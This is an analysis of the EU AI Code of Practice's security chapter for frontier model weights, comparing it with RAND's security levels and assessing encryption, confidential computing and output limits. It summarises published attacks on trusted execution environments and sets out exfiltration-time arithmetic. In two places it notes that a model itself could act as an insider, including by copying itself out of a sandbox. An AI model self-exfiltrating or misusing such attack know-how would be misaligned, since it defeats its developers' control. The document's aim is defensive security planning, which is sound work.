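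The signatory must also estimate in the Framework when it will have a model above the highest tier it has reached. It can naturally use these forecasts for the "expected capabilities" in Measure 6.1. A signatory that expects to have a model much better at hacking within six months cannot credibly set a security goal that fits only its current model.

A signatory that meets its Security Goal must still assess whether the risk of theft is acceptable. Suppose it defends its model only against the ten-person gang, and a state could steal the model. Measure 3.4 requires the signatory to estimate the probability and severity of harm from each systemic risk, and such a theft would add to both. Commitment 4 then requires it to judge the risk against its own criteria, with a safety margin for defences that fail. A narrow goal makes it harder to justify calling the risk acceptable, which gives signatories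 a reason to name states in the goal even on the looser reading. That incentive is limited, though, because the signatory writes both the criteria and the goal.

Measure 6.2 lets a signatory phase in its defences "in line with the increase in model capabilities", so a tight budget does not justify delay. This permission covers only the defences, so a signatory should specify from the start which attackers it must stop, even if it adds some defences later.

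A company cannot take back stolen weights, so it matters when it strengthens its security. Measure 1.1 refers to the mitigations a signatory would need "once each systemic risk tier is reached", which could suggest that the signatory may wait for test results before doing so. By then, the dangerous weights would already be on less secure systems. METR's template avoids this problem by requiring the stronger security "before developing" a model that reaches the tier. Measure 4.2 also supports early action, since it requires signatories to respond as soon as they can reasonably foresee that the risks will become unacceptable.

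### A Security Goal before and after a higher tier

A hypothetical signatory is training a new model. For cyber offence, it borrows a tier from METR's template. A model reaches this tier when it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Early in training, the model manages only two-hour challenges. The company expects it to reach the eight-hour tier in about four months and writes a first Security Goal. Two months later, the company revises the goal. Apart from METR's threshold and the Code's minimum, the details are invented.

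| | First goal | Revised goal |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges the model solves half the time | Two hours | Five hours |
| Outside criminals | Ten professionals, several months, up to EUR 1 million | The same, plus gangs with up to EUR 10 million |
| Insiders | Staff, contractors, infiltrators, the model itself and accidental leaks | The same |
| States | None expected yet | State hacking teams, except top-priority operations by the strongest agencies |
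| Next deadline | Review the goal before the eight-hour tier | Finish the new defences before the eight-hour tier |

The first goal is open to criticism because the company already forecasts an eight-hour model, and Measure 6.1 requires it to take expected capabilities into account. It would be safer to name state teams now and use the staging rule to postpone the most expensive defences.

The company tests the model each time it doubles the computing power used in training, which is one of the trigger points METR suggests. These tests may understate what the model could do with better tools and prompts, so the company keeps a safety margin and acts when the model reaches five-hour challenges rather than eight-hour ones. It revises the goal and checks its defences against the new attackers. If the defences are not ready and the risk would become unacceptable without them, Measure 4.2 requires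 the company to stop training until they are ready. Its chips might then stand idle for weeks, so it has a financial reason to start work on the defences early.

The revised goal excludes the strongest state operations because the company knows of no reliable defence against them. The company has to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, and might argue that the very few states capable of such an operation already have skilled hackers and would gain little from the model. On the strict reading, the AI Office could challenge the exclusion if the company's own risk scenarios include such a theft. On the looser reading, the company could have left states out of the revised goal entirely and strengthened its defences only against criminals.

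The company updates its Framework to describe the new defences, and gives the AI Office access to the updated version within five business days of approving it. It describes the revised goal in the Model Report, which is normally due by the time it places the model on the market. Once the model reaches the eight-hour tier, the company must define a higher one, perhaps at forty hours, and decide what security a model at that level would need.

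## How the Code relates to RAND's security levels

Every signatory must plan for an outside attacker with ten professionals, several months and a million euros. This description matches a category in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) almost word for word. The report examines what it would take to protect the weights of frontier models from attackers of five strengths, and proposes a security level for each. The final text of the Code does not mention these levels and cites the report only once, as an example of guidance. But "SL3" and the other levels are common shorthand, as in METR's template, so it matters whether a company that follows the Code can claim to meet one of them.

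### How RAND built the scale

RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, though its conclusion gives the number as 31. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them as senior security staff. The rest were government security specialists, security industry experts, independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organisations, and two specialists in insider threats. RAND also drew on academic papers, commercial security reports and official guidance.

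From these sources RAND compiled 38 routes to model weights, which it calls attack vectors, in nine categories. They range from exploiting unpatched software to bribing staff and seizing a site by military force. RAND included a route if it found evidence of a real attack of that kind, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to cases that are not public.

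The experts then helped to score each route from 1 to 5 for attackers of each strength. A score of 1 means a single operation has at most a 20 percent chance of success against an average technology company with basic security, and a 5 means the chance is more than 80 percent. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if stealing them would take further steps. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the scores are informed judgements rather than measured success rates.

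RAND largely used these scores to assign defences to levels. It placed each defence at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on the route the defence blocks. Bribery, for example, scores 1 for amateurs and lone professionals but 4 for criminal syndicates, so defences against it start at the level meant to stop syndicates. Planting a trained candidate in a job at the company scores 1 for syndicates and 3 for ordinary state operations, so defences against it start one level higher. RAND then adjusted the lists in further rounds with the experts, partly to give each system several layers of defence.

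| Level | Attackers it should stop | People | Time | Budget | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Multi-factor authentication, access logs, commercial security products |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals making opportunistic attempts | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, 256-bit encryption, penetration tests by outsiders |
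| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | A few central storage locations, interfaces that resist copying, an insider threat programme |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading states | 100 people from various professions | One year | Up to $10 million | Confidential computing, limits on output built into hardware |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the strongest states | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Weights cut off from all networks except in production use, supervised access for everyone |

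The figures for OC3 describe outside attackers. Each level also includes every defence from the levels below it. Between OC3 and OC4, the people and the budget both grow tenfold, and OC4 attackers gain advantages that a gang cannot easily buy, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. Nine of the 38 routes score 1 for every attacker up to OC3 but higher for states. They include armed break-ins and side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from physical traces such as a machine's electromagnetic emissions. (RAND's own text gives the number as eight, and one of its figures as about a dozen.)

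### The Code's attacker and OC3

| Element | RAND's OC3 | The Code's non-state external threats |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | "roughly less capable than or comparable to" | "roughly comparable to" |
| People | Ten "experienced professionals in information security" | Ten "experienced, professional individuals in cybersecurity" |
| Time | "several months" | "several months" |
| Budget for the operation | Up to $1 million | Up to EUR 1 million |
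| Infrastructure | "major preexisting cyberattack infrastructure" | "major pre-existing cyberattack infrastructure" |
| Access at the start | None | None |
| Type of attacker | Anyone with these resources | Non-state actors only |
| Insiders | Part of the same category | Defined separately |

The two attackers have the same resources, except that their budgets are in different currencies. RAND's phrase "less capable than" explicitly includes weaker attackers. The Code lacks this phrase, but defences that stop ten professionals should generally also stop a smaller group.

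The Code's minimum covers only non-state actors, whereas RAND classifies operations by their resources and treats the names of its categories as illustrations. A government team of ten with a budget of $1 million would therefore belong in RAND's OC3 but fall outside the Code's minimum.

The Code defines insiders more broadly than RAND does. RAND's insiders, such as a senior member of the research team, have significant access but much less money and expertise than the ten-person syndicate. The Code sets no limit on an insider's resources, and it adds AI models and accidental leaks, whereas RAND describes only human attackers. The Code's definition also includes spies who have infiltrated the company, whoever sent them. RAND gives a syndicate at most a 20 percent chance of planting a trained candidate, but gives an ordinary state operation 40 to 60 percent. Read literally, the Code therefore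 requires signatories to plan for some attackers well above OC3. Its minimum includes a spy whom a state has placed on the research team, even though it excludes the same state's hackers working from abroad.

### Whether the Code's minimum amounts to SL3

RAND defines an SL3 system as one that "can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats". Every Security Goal must name both kinds of attacker, so a signatory whose defences meet even the narrowest goal has roughly reached SL3. SL2 would not be enough, because it does not cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks for an SL2 system.

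However, RAND also gives each level a benchmark, a list of the minimum measures it estimates a system needs. The measures in Appendix 4 fall short of the SL3 benchmark. A company that has implemented all the Appendix 4 measures can say that it follows the Code's list, but to say that it has reached SL3 it needs further evidence, such as results from tests in which skilled attackers tried and failed to take the weights.

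Two other features of the Code make the comparison looser. RAND's definition includes a vague probability ("likely"), but the Code does not specify how reliably defences must stop the attackers named in the goal. Two signatories could therefore name the same attackers and accept very different chances that they succeed. Signatories may also phase in their defences, so a company can comply with the Code before it has all the defences SL3 requires.

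### Appendix 4 and the SL3 measures

Appendix 4 contains 25 objectives, each with at least one measure for reaching it. Many of the measures come from the lower half of RAND's scale. Multi-factor authentication and the ban on shared accounts are SL1 measures. Strong password enforcement, a separate guest network, 256-bit encryption and bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who report security flaws) belong to SL2. The measures that first appear at SL3 include interfaces that make the weights hard to copy and 802.1X, a protocol that checks a device's identity before letting it join a network.

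Where the two lists cover the same subject, the Code is usually less specific:

| Subject | RAND at SL3 | Appendix 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Software updates | Critical updates within two days on personal devices and seven on production systems | "Regular" updates |
| Zero trust (checking every request, even from inside the network) | The "Advanced" level of a US government maturity model | No level given |
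| Stored copies of the weights | A small number of central locations | A register of all locations, with no limit on their number |
| People with the most flexible access | At most 100 with output-limited access, 50 on an isolated network and 20 able to make copies | A limit on the number, with no figure |
| Site inspections | Hourly for intruders and monthly for devices, as examples | "Regular" inspections |
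| Red-teaming (simulated attacks) | An elite external team with access to design and code | "Frequent", as appropriate |

The Code's vaguer wording allows for differences between companies' systems, and a number in a legal text can soon be out of date. But the wording also lets a company that installs updates once a month claim to do so regularly, and RAND would rate that pace SL1 at best.

Some SL3 measures have no counterpart in Appendix 4. RAND recommends that at least two people approve any change to sensitive code, and that weights be stored on machines that don't also run less secure workloads. It also recommends decoy systems that reveal intruders, and two independent layers of security so that a single failure does not expose the weights.

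The most serious omission concerns suppliers. SL3 requires any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach sensitive material to be as secure as the company itself, and Appendix 4 has no similar requirement. RAND gives OC3 attackers a score of 4, meaning a 60 to 80 percent chance of success, both for attacks through the services and equipment a company uses and for attacks through outside code that it builds into its own. Those odds assume a target with only basic security, and a signatory's other defences might reduce them. But a gang that cannot get past the company's own login system could still tamper with a software package that its engineers install. A signatory that takes its Security Goal seriously would have to add supplier checks under Measure 6.2, which treats Appendix 4 as a minimum.

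Appendix 4 goes further than SL3 in a few respects. It calls for periodic integrity tests of staff, which RAND reserves for SL4. It also mentions confidential computing, in which special hardware protects data while a chip is processing it. RAND places this at SL4. In mid-2024 it judged that the technology was not yet ready for production use, though the experts overwhelmingly saw it as an important next step. Appendix 4 also includes sandboxes to stop a model from copying itself out, as well as checks for tampered training data. RAND left out data poisoning because it was studying the theft of weights.

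### What "as appropriate" changes

Five of the 25 measures are qualified by the words "as appropriate": encryption in storage and transport, confidential computing, external security reviews, red-teaming and bug bounties. The qualification is sensible for confidential computing, which was immature when the drafters wrote the Code. It is harder to justify for external reviews. At SL2, which covers defence against a lone professional with $10,000, RAND already expects an accredited outside organisation to review the system and try to break in. The Code is less demanding, as it requires outside reviews only if a signatory's own expertise is inadequate, and even then only as appropriate.

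This wording does not make the measures optional, though. The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, and signatories recognise in the recitals that appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art. A company that does not use confidential computing should therefore be able to explain why its model does not need it or why it would not help. Cost alone would be a weak explanation, since it is not part of the definition.

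### What Measure 7.3 obliges a signatory to report

The Code explicitly refers to RAND only once, in Measure 7.3(3), which covers the security part of the Model Report. The signatory must describe its Security Goal, all its security mitigations and how these meet the goal. It must also explain how closely the mitigations follow international standards or other guidance, "such as the RAND Securing AI Model Weights report".

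This is a duty to report and does not require a signatory to reach SL3 or any other level. The words "such as" make RAND's work an example, and "or" suggests that a company may compare itself with an international standard instead. A signatory could state that its defences align poorly with all of these benchmarks and still satisfy this point, but it would then have to show by other means that its defences meet the Security Goal.

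The signatory cannot leave the subject out, however, because it follows the word "including", which makes it part of the required minimum. It would also be hard to argue that RAND's report is irrelevant when the Code cites it as relevant guidance. If the signatory compares its defences only with a general standard, the AI Office could reasonably ask how they compare with the SL3 list, particularly on suppliers. The signatory would answer the Office in the Model Report, while the public might see only a high-level summary.

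The Office would learn little from a claim of "SL3" alone. The claim could mean that the company has implemented every SL3 measure, has implemented most of them, or believes its defences would stop an OC3 attacker. The abbreviation is also ambiguous, because ISA/IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems, has security levels with the same names. A useful report would go through RAND's measures and explain each gap. Earlier drafts of the Code named RAND's SL3, which would have made such a comparison hard to avoid.

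### Other standards a signatory could use

ISO/IEC 27001 is the international standard for managing information security. It requires an organisation to assess its risks, choose controls and keep reviewing the results, and outside auditors can certify that it does so. But the standard does not specify what kind of attacker the controls must stop, and the organisation decides which parts of its business the certificate covers. A company could hold a valid certificate for its customer service and leave out the cluster where it trains its models. Even a certificate that covers the whole company is useful mainly as evidence that it manages security methodically, and is little evidence that it could stop ten professionals who had several months to attack it.

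The US standards body NIST publishes a much more detailed catalogue of controls, SP 800-53, originally written for federal information systems. Its low, moderate and high baselines depend on how much harm a breach would do rather than on who the attacker is. A signatory could use the catalogue to find precise wording for controls that Appendix 4 describes only briefly, but would still have to work out which controls it needs to meet its Security Goal.

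RAND proposed fixed levels because flexible frameworks allow organisations to reach "wildly different conceptions" of what good security requires. It considers this acceptable when a company risks only its own money, but a problem when all of society depends on the result. RAND's levels incorporate existing standards. SL3 includes the measures in NIST SP 800-171, which was written for contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified US government information. A signatory that cites only SP 800-171 has therefore covered only part of SL3. SL4 includes FedRAMP High, a US standard for cloud services, and SL5 requires protection equivalent to that for top secret material.

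These documents also differ in legal weight. In the Code's recitals, signatories recognise that they "may be able to rely on international standards" that cover the chapter's provisions. This could apply to ISO/IEC 27001 where it overlaps with Appendix 4, but RAND's report is not an international standard. A European harmonised standard would carry more weight than either, since complying with it gives a presumption of conformity that the Code does not, and it would eventually replace the Code. If that standard were built around management processes, as ISO/IEC 27001 is, it could replace protection against a named attacker with a less demanding requirement.

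### Objections to RAND's scale

The experts disagreed about the upper levels. Some believed that the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights (some insisted on the low tens) and whether limiting a system's output can prevent theft without burdening researchers too much. These disputes are a good reason for caution about any claim to have reached SL4 or SL5. They affect the Code's minimum less, because the experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and differed only over details at SL3.

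It is also questionable to group a criminal gang with a disgruntled researcher, since only the researcher already has access. RAND argues that robust defence against each takes a comparable investment, and the SL3 list combines the measures needed for both. This grouping is useful for planning a budget but less so for judging a particular company, because strong defences against hackers do not compensate for weak ones against insiders. The Code's separate definitions are clearer because a signatory's goal has to address each group.

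The scores may also be out of date, because they are from 2024 and RAND marked several attack routes, including social engineering and attacks on machine-learning software, as likely to change very quickly. Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report, warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly empower attackers with few resources. If so, ten professionals with a million euros can do more each year, and a list of measures that was enough for OC3 in 2024 may no longer be enough. The Code's definition partly adjusts to this because it describes the attackers without specifying their techniques, but a signatory that treats RAND's list as fixed would miss the change.

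Some uses of the scale go beyond what RAND intended. RAND wrote that its benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and that security teams should adapt them to their own systems. A later RAND study of compliance regimes in sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals, and health care found that such a regime needs leadership and institutional capacity, security requirements, verification, and enforcement. The levels supply only a rough version of the security requirements. In the EU, the AI Office would have to provide most of the rest.

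The scale also covers only weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the approach to training methods and similar knowledge. It lists 44 attack routes and defines five separate "insight security levels", which a signatory could use to fill Appendix 4's gap on training methods.

### Work to specify SL4 and SL5

Appendix 4 offers little help to a signatory that names states as threats in its Security Goal, so the signatory has to look elsewhere for measures. RAND offers benchmarks for SL4 and SL5, but stated in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. RAND's SL5 list includes several measures that developers would first have to create, but leaves out any that depended on new scientific research.

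The most detailed attempt to fill this gap is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026). It is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, meaning that it selects controls from that catalogue and adapts them to AI data centres. The first version appeared in March 2026, with an update on 4 June, and contains 43 controls in ten families. It concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff because companies have to plan these years ahead. For example, a company cannot easily add shielding against electromagnetic leaks to a finished data centre. The goal is to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

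The document has no legal status under the AI Act, despite its name. A signatory could cite it in a Model Report as "other relevant guidance" and use it to show that its next data centre will be ready for stronger attackers. That would support a staged plan under Measure 6.2, but it would not protect a model the company is training now. Nevo proposes a national sprint in the United States to reach SL5, which suggests that he does not expect companies to reach it quickly on their own. The Code gives governments no comparable role, so a European signatory that wanted SL5 would have to seek such help outside the Code.

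## Protecting weights in storage, in transit and in use

Appendix 4 pairs each security objective with a measure for reaching it. Under Measure 6.2, a signatory must meet each objective but may deviate from a listed measure, for instance because its infrastructure works differently. It must then use an alternative that achieves the same objective and justify that alternative in its Model Report.

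Appendix 4.2 expects a signatory to keep encryption keys on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip that belongs to a single machine. A company with thousands of servers may prefer a hardware security module, a dedicated device that holds keys for many machines. This should be acceptable, because it protects stored weights at least as well. A confidentiality clause in employment contracts would not be an acceptable substitute, because it doesn't stop anyone from reading the files. The Code's recitals encourage substitutes that achieve equal or better results more efficiently.

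The wording of an objective determines how good a substitute must be. Of the 14 objectives in Appendices 4.1 to 4.3, six require only the "reduction" of a risk. Seven require "prevention", including five of the six in Appendix 4.2, which protects the weights most directly. No defence can prevent theft by every conceivable attacker, so "prevention" presumably covers only the attackers in the Security Goal, though that is still a demanding standard.

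The qualification "as appropriate" applies to some of the measures but none of the objectives. A signatory may therefore decide that confidential computing is not appropriate for its servers, but it must still prevent unauthorised access to the weights while they are in use.

A hypothetical model with 1.05 trillion parameters illustrates where each measure acts. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up 2.1 terabytes. Its developer trains the model on a large cluster of chips, stores the weights, and copies them to the inference servers that answer customers' requests.

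### Keeping intruders off the network

An outside attacker usually has to get into the company's network before reaching the training cluster. The general measures in Appendix 4.1 make this harder. Multi-factor authentication makes a stolen password less useful, device checks keep unknown laptops off the network, email filters block many phishing messages, and software updates fix known flaws.

All of these measures are mature, and large companies have used them for years. Their main drawbacks are staff time and inconvenience. On a training cluster, updates are probably the most disruptive of them, because installing them can mean interrupting a run on thousands of chips, so engineers have a reason to postpone them.

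Each measure also has a gap. An email filter does not stop a phone call from someone posing as the IT department. Multi-factor authentication helps little once malware controls a laptop on which an employee has already logged in, and updates cannot fix a flaw that the software's maker has not discovered. For removable media, Appendix 4.1 lists only "policies", which will not stop someone willing to break them unless the company also disables the ports. This gap matters because a pocket-sized portable drive can hold 2.1 terabytes.

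### Tracking and encrypting every copy

Training produces many copies of the weights. The training program regularly saves a checkpoint, a snapshot containing the full set of weights, so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work. Other teams copy some checkpoints for testing and fine-tuning, and after a few months there may be copies in dozens of places.

Appendix 4.2 requires a company to account for all stored copies of the weights in a secure registry of the devices and locations that hold them. The registry shows the security team what to protect and helps the company find every copy when it wants to delete a model, though it does not block theft. It takes little work to maintain if the storage software updates it automatically, but it will soon be incomplete if employees have to update it by hand. Even an automatic registry misses copies that someone makes outside the approved software,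 so the company also needs to search its systems for large unregistered files.

The next objective, preventing unauthorised copying to "unmanaged devices", covers such copies. The Code does not define the term, but it presumably means devices that the company does not administer, such as an employee's own computer. The listed measure combines access controls with alerts. An alert alone does not stop copying, and on a fast network there is little time to react. At 10 gigabits per second, the example model's weights take 28 minutes to copy, so if nobody reads an overnight alert until morning, the thief will have finished. A careful thief could also copy the weights to a managed device first and move them on from there, so the company should treat any unusual transfer of weights as suspicious.

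Encryption protects the files if someone steals a disk, finds an old backup or intercepts a transfer between data centres. The Code calls for at least 256-bit security, which no known attack can break by trying keys. Encrypting the files takes little computing time. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a peak of about 13.9 gigabytes per second for 256-bit encryption on one processor core of an Intel server. At that speed, a single core could encrypt the example model in about two and a half minutes.

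The difficult part is protecting the keys. A TPM is too slow to encrypt terabytes, so it normally protects a master key that unlocks the others. This makes the master key hard to extract and use elsewhere. However, an intruder who takes over a server that is allowed to decrypt the weights can make the server decrypt them. Attackers have also found flaws in TPMs. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) cites one attack, TPM-Fail, that requires no physical access. Cloud customers often get a virtual TPM, which is software that the cloud company runs, and the Code does not specify whether this counts as a TPM. A signatory that relies on one would be wise to justify it as a substitute.

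The company also has to avoid leaving decrypted copies behind. Appendix 4.2 allows decryption only for legitimate use and only into non-persistent memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. A server may therefore load readable weights into working memory but not save them to its disk. This protects the company if someone steals the server or buys its discarded drives. The technique is mature, but engineers can easily overlook the copies that software makes automatically, such as the memory dump that an operating system writes to disk after a crash. The training program must also encrypt each checkpoint before saving it. These measures do not stop malware from reading the weights directly from working memory.

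### Confidential computing

Chips need the weights in readable form to compute an answer, and anyone who controls a server's operating system can normally read its memory. In a rented data centre, that may include the cloud company's administrators. Confidential computing aims to block this access. The processor creates a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that the operating system cannot read, and encrypts its memory with keys that the operating system never receives.

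Large AI models run mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), so the protection has to extend to them. Nvidia first offered this with its Hopper generation of chips, which includes the H100. The company has published few details, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the design by observing the software and reading Nvidia's patents. Simplified, it works as follows:

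1. The server's main processor starts a virtual machine inside a protected area.
2. The GPU checks the signatures on its own firmware as it starts, and blocks most outside access to its memory and settings.
3. The virtual machine and the GPU agree on secret keys, which they use to protect the data that passes between them.
4. The GPU produces a signed report on its firmware and settings. The signing key derives from a secret that Nvidia builds into the chip.
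5. A verifier checks the signature against Nvidia's certificates and compares the report with a list of approved values.

The last two steps are called attestation, and the main processor has a similar procedure. A company can set its key server to release the decryption key for the weights only after both reports pass. The Code is right to specify "attested" environments, because without attestation the key server might send the key to an unprotected machine.

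This arrangement can stop a dishonest cloud administrator, or an intruder who controls the server from outside the protected area. It does not protect against flaws in the inference software, which runs inside that area with full access to the weights. It also offers little protection if an employee with the right permissions adds a malicious program to the approved list.

Weights also have to be decrypted before a chip can compute with them. Gu and colleagues explain that on the H100, data in GPU memory is unencrypted while the chip works on it. Access controls and the chip's dense packaging protect it. Asad and Grunseid describe weights on the newer B200 as encrypted even in GPU memory, but they assumed the system was secure and measured only its speed.

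### What confidential computing costs

Asad and Grunseid ran the same workloads with confidential computing switched on and off on one server with eight B200 GPUs. Both work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field. They found the following losses of speed:

| Workload | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| Answering requests on four GPUs, well configured | About 1.5% |
| Answering requests on eight GPUs, well configured | About 3% |
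| The same on eight GPUs, but with short answers | About 14% |
| Answering requests on one GPU with unmodified software | 35 to 39% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10 to 13% |

The large loss of speed with unmodified software came mainly from how it moved data between the processor and the GPU. Patches and better settings reduced the loss on one GPU to below 1 percent. The slowdown in training is harder to avoid, because the GPUs constantly exchange data and have to encrypt it. A 100-day training run would take 110 to 113 days. With a faster 8-bit number format, the loss rose to 24 percent.

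These results do not establish the overhead for the largest models. Each B200 has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so at two bytes per parameter the example model would need at least 12 GPUs and would not fit on the eight-GPU test server. It would fit at 4 bits per parameter. Spreading a model over several servers is harder under confidential computing, because data cannot move directly from the network to GPU memory and must pass through the main processors. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the effect of this. Frontier training runs use far more than eight GPUs, so 10 to 13 percent is probably the low end of the overhead a developer would face. New hardware standards may eventually allow direct transfers, but the tested system did not support them.

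Cost is therefore a weak reason to reject confidential computing for inference in 2026, at least for models that fit on one server. The technology has improved since 2024, when RAND judged it not yet ready for production. A signatory could still plausibly argue that confidential computing is not "appropriate" for training a frontier model, but it would have to protect the weights in use some other way, such as by training on a cluster in its own building, where no outside administrators or customers share the machines.

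### Known weaknesses

Outsiders can check only part of Nvidia's design. Gu and colleagues scanned the control registers of an H100, which hold its settings, and found that 1,042 positions still returned values with the protection on. Nvidia has not publicly documented what all of them do. The contents of commands to the GPU were encrypted, but much of the accompanying information was not, so someone in control of the server could follow the activity and might be able to repeat or reorder commands. These findings concern information about the traffic, not theft of the weights. The researchers could not reach a conclusion about CUDA, Nvidia's main software layer for running programs on its GPUs, because important parts are closed source.

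The GPU's protection also depends on the main processor's protected area, so an attacker who breaks into that area undermines both. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) demonstrated such an attack in *TEE.fail*, using a device they built for under $1,000 that sits between a server's processor and its memory and observes the encrypted traffic. The processors always produce the same encrypted output for the same data at the same address, so the researchers could recover secrets from the patterns. They extracted the key behind Intel's attestation from a fully updated machine. With it, they could forge attestation reports, and they ran unprotected GPU workloads that still passed Nvidia's attestation.

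This result matters for weight security because the Code's ten professionals, who have up to EUR 1 million, could easily afford the attack. They may not need to enter the company's data centre. If a key server accepts any machine with a valid report, a thief could tamper with a machine elsewhere and use a false report to request the key to the weights. The thief would still need a copy of the encrypted files, but encryption is supposed to make such a copy worthless.

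AMD and Intel do not intend to fix the weakness to physical attacks on current chips. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD's protection does not cover physical attacks and that the company plans no mitigation. Intel (2025) also treats them as out of scope. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that a software update for the processor cannot change how the processor encrypts memory. Sakurai considers it unrealistic as of 2026 to wait for a robust hardware fix.

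Companies can reduce the danger by releasing keys only to machines they know are in guarded buildings. Sakurai proposes that an organisation certify the unique identity number of each of its processors. A key server would then compare the certified number with the one in the attestation report. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in his tests. It defeats false reports from machines elsewhere, but his threat model excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's own machines.

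That exclusion makes physical security essential to confidential computing. Appendix 4.2 requires signatories to admit only the staff who need access to data centres and other sensitive workplaces, and to inspect these sites regularly for unauthorised people and devices. Guards, locks and cameras are well established but expensive, and access restrictions slow repairs. Inspectors should look inside servers as well as around the room, because a device like the one in the experiment is small and sits at the memory slots. Inspections are less likely to catch a technician with a valid badge, or hardware that someone altered before delivery. A signatory that rents its servers has to rely on the cloud company for all these measures.

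Some attacks need no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracts a root secret from Milan, one generation of AMD server chips. The processor derives its attestation key from this secret. A signatory should therefore check which processor generations its key server trusts, as well as where the machines are.

GPUs can also be vulnerable to Rowhammer, a technique in which a program accesses memory so intensively that it flips bits in neighbouring cells. *GPUBreach* (2026) used it to take control of a GPU and then of the main processor, which made it possible to tamper with models and steal cryptographic keys. The paper demonstrated the full attack on only one GPU and did not target confidential computing specifically. Still, the attack is a good reason not to let outside customers run their own code on machines that hold secret weights.

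This research supports using confidential computing as an additional layer of protection. It makes the weights much harder for a remote intruder or a curious administrator to access, but a signatory that relied on it alone would struggle to show that it would stop a well-funded gang from doing so.

### Access to a running model

Many people and programs need to use a model but don't need its files. Customers send requests through an API, researchers run tests, and engineers use debugging tools. Appendix 4.3 covers these interfaces. A well-designed interface lets a researcher query the model or start a training job, but not read out the weights.

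Signatories must authorise only the people and software that need access, enforce this with multi-factor authentication, and check the permissions at least every six months. The checks catch accounts that should no longer exist, such as that of an employee who has changed teams. They take some of managers' time and rely on ordinary tools. But a forgotten account could stay open for up to six months, and the outside attackers described in the Code need only "several months" for their whole operation. Signatories would do better to remove access on the day someone's job changes and use the six-monthly check to find mistakes.

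The requirement also fits people better than software. A program cannot type in a code from a phone, so a company would need an equivalent, such as a short-lived digital certificate tied to one machine. The substitution rule should allow this.

Signatories must also have each interface reviewed for security flaws or leaks, either by a security team or through automated reviews at least as strict as the best they use for other sensitive code. The standard for automated reviews is relative, so a company whose reviews are all weak could meet it with another weak review. Thorough human review is slow and expensive, and developers change their inference software often. Automated review can keep up with these changes but may miss flaws that arise from how several harmless-looking components interact.

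Finally, signatories must limit the number of people who can get around the hardened interfaces. These are typically engineers with administrator rights on the servers, who could copy the files. Anyone who steals such an engineer's login could do the same, so a smaller group gives an attacker fewer targets. But if only three people have the rights needed to repair the training cluster and all of them are asleep when it fails, thousands of chips may stand idle until morning. Appendix 4.4 adds background checks for people who have or might obtain access to the weights.

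### How output limits slow a theft

A model's weights are far larger than its normal answers, so a company can limit how much data leaves its servers without disturbing customers. The Code lists output rate limiting as an example of a way to harden an interface. The time a thief needs to send the weights out is their size in bits (the number of parameters times the bits per parameter) divided by the connection speed in bits per second. The example model has 1.05 trillion parameters, so at 16 bits each its weights come to 16.8 trillion bits.

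| Storage format | Size | At 100 megabits per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bytes per parameter | 2.1 terabytes | 47 hours | 194 days |
| 4 bits per parameter | 525 gigabytes | 12 hours | 49 days |

Storing each parameter in 4 bits cuts the time needed to steal the weights to a quarter. The compressed weights are less precise, but the model usually remains useful. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) identifies compression as a way to make theft more feasible, and suggests making weights harder to compress as one defence. A company that bases its speed limit on the full-size files will therefore overestimate its protection. At 1 megabit per second, stealing the full-size weights takes over six months, and the attackers described in the Code might give up before then. Stealing the compressed weights takes seven weeks, well within the time those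 attackers would spend. To make the compressed theft last a year, the company would have to cap the speed at about 0.13 megabits per second.

Such a low cap may work for a small text service, but not for a large one. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, a server with eight GPUs produced about 5,700 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, or about 0.18 megabits per second at roughly four bytes per token. A company with 1,000 such servers would send out 180 megabits per second in ordinary answers. A thief who controlled the software on all of them and hid stolen data in 1 percent of the output would extract the compressed weights in about 27 days. The company therefore has to consider its total output as well as the limit on each server.

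Images and video are a bigger problem because they contain far more data than text. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* proposes separating the servers that hold a language model's weights from those that assemble the final output. The connection between them then needs to carry only the language model's own output, so its data limit can be much lower.

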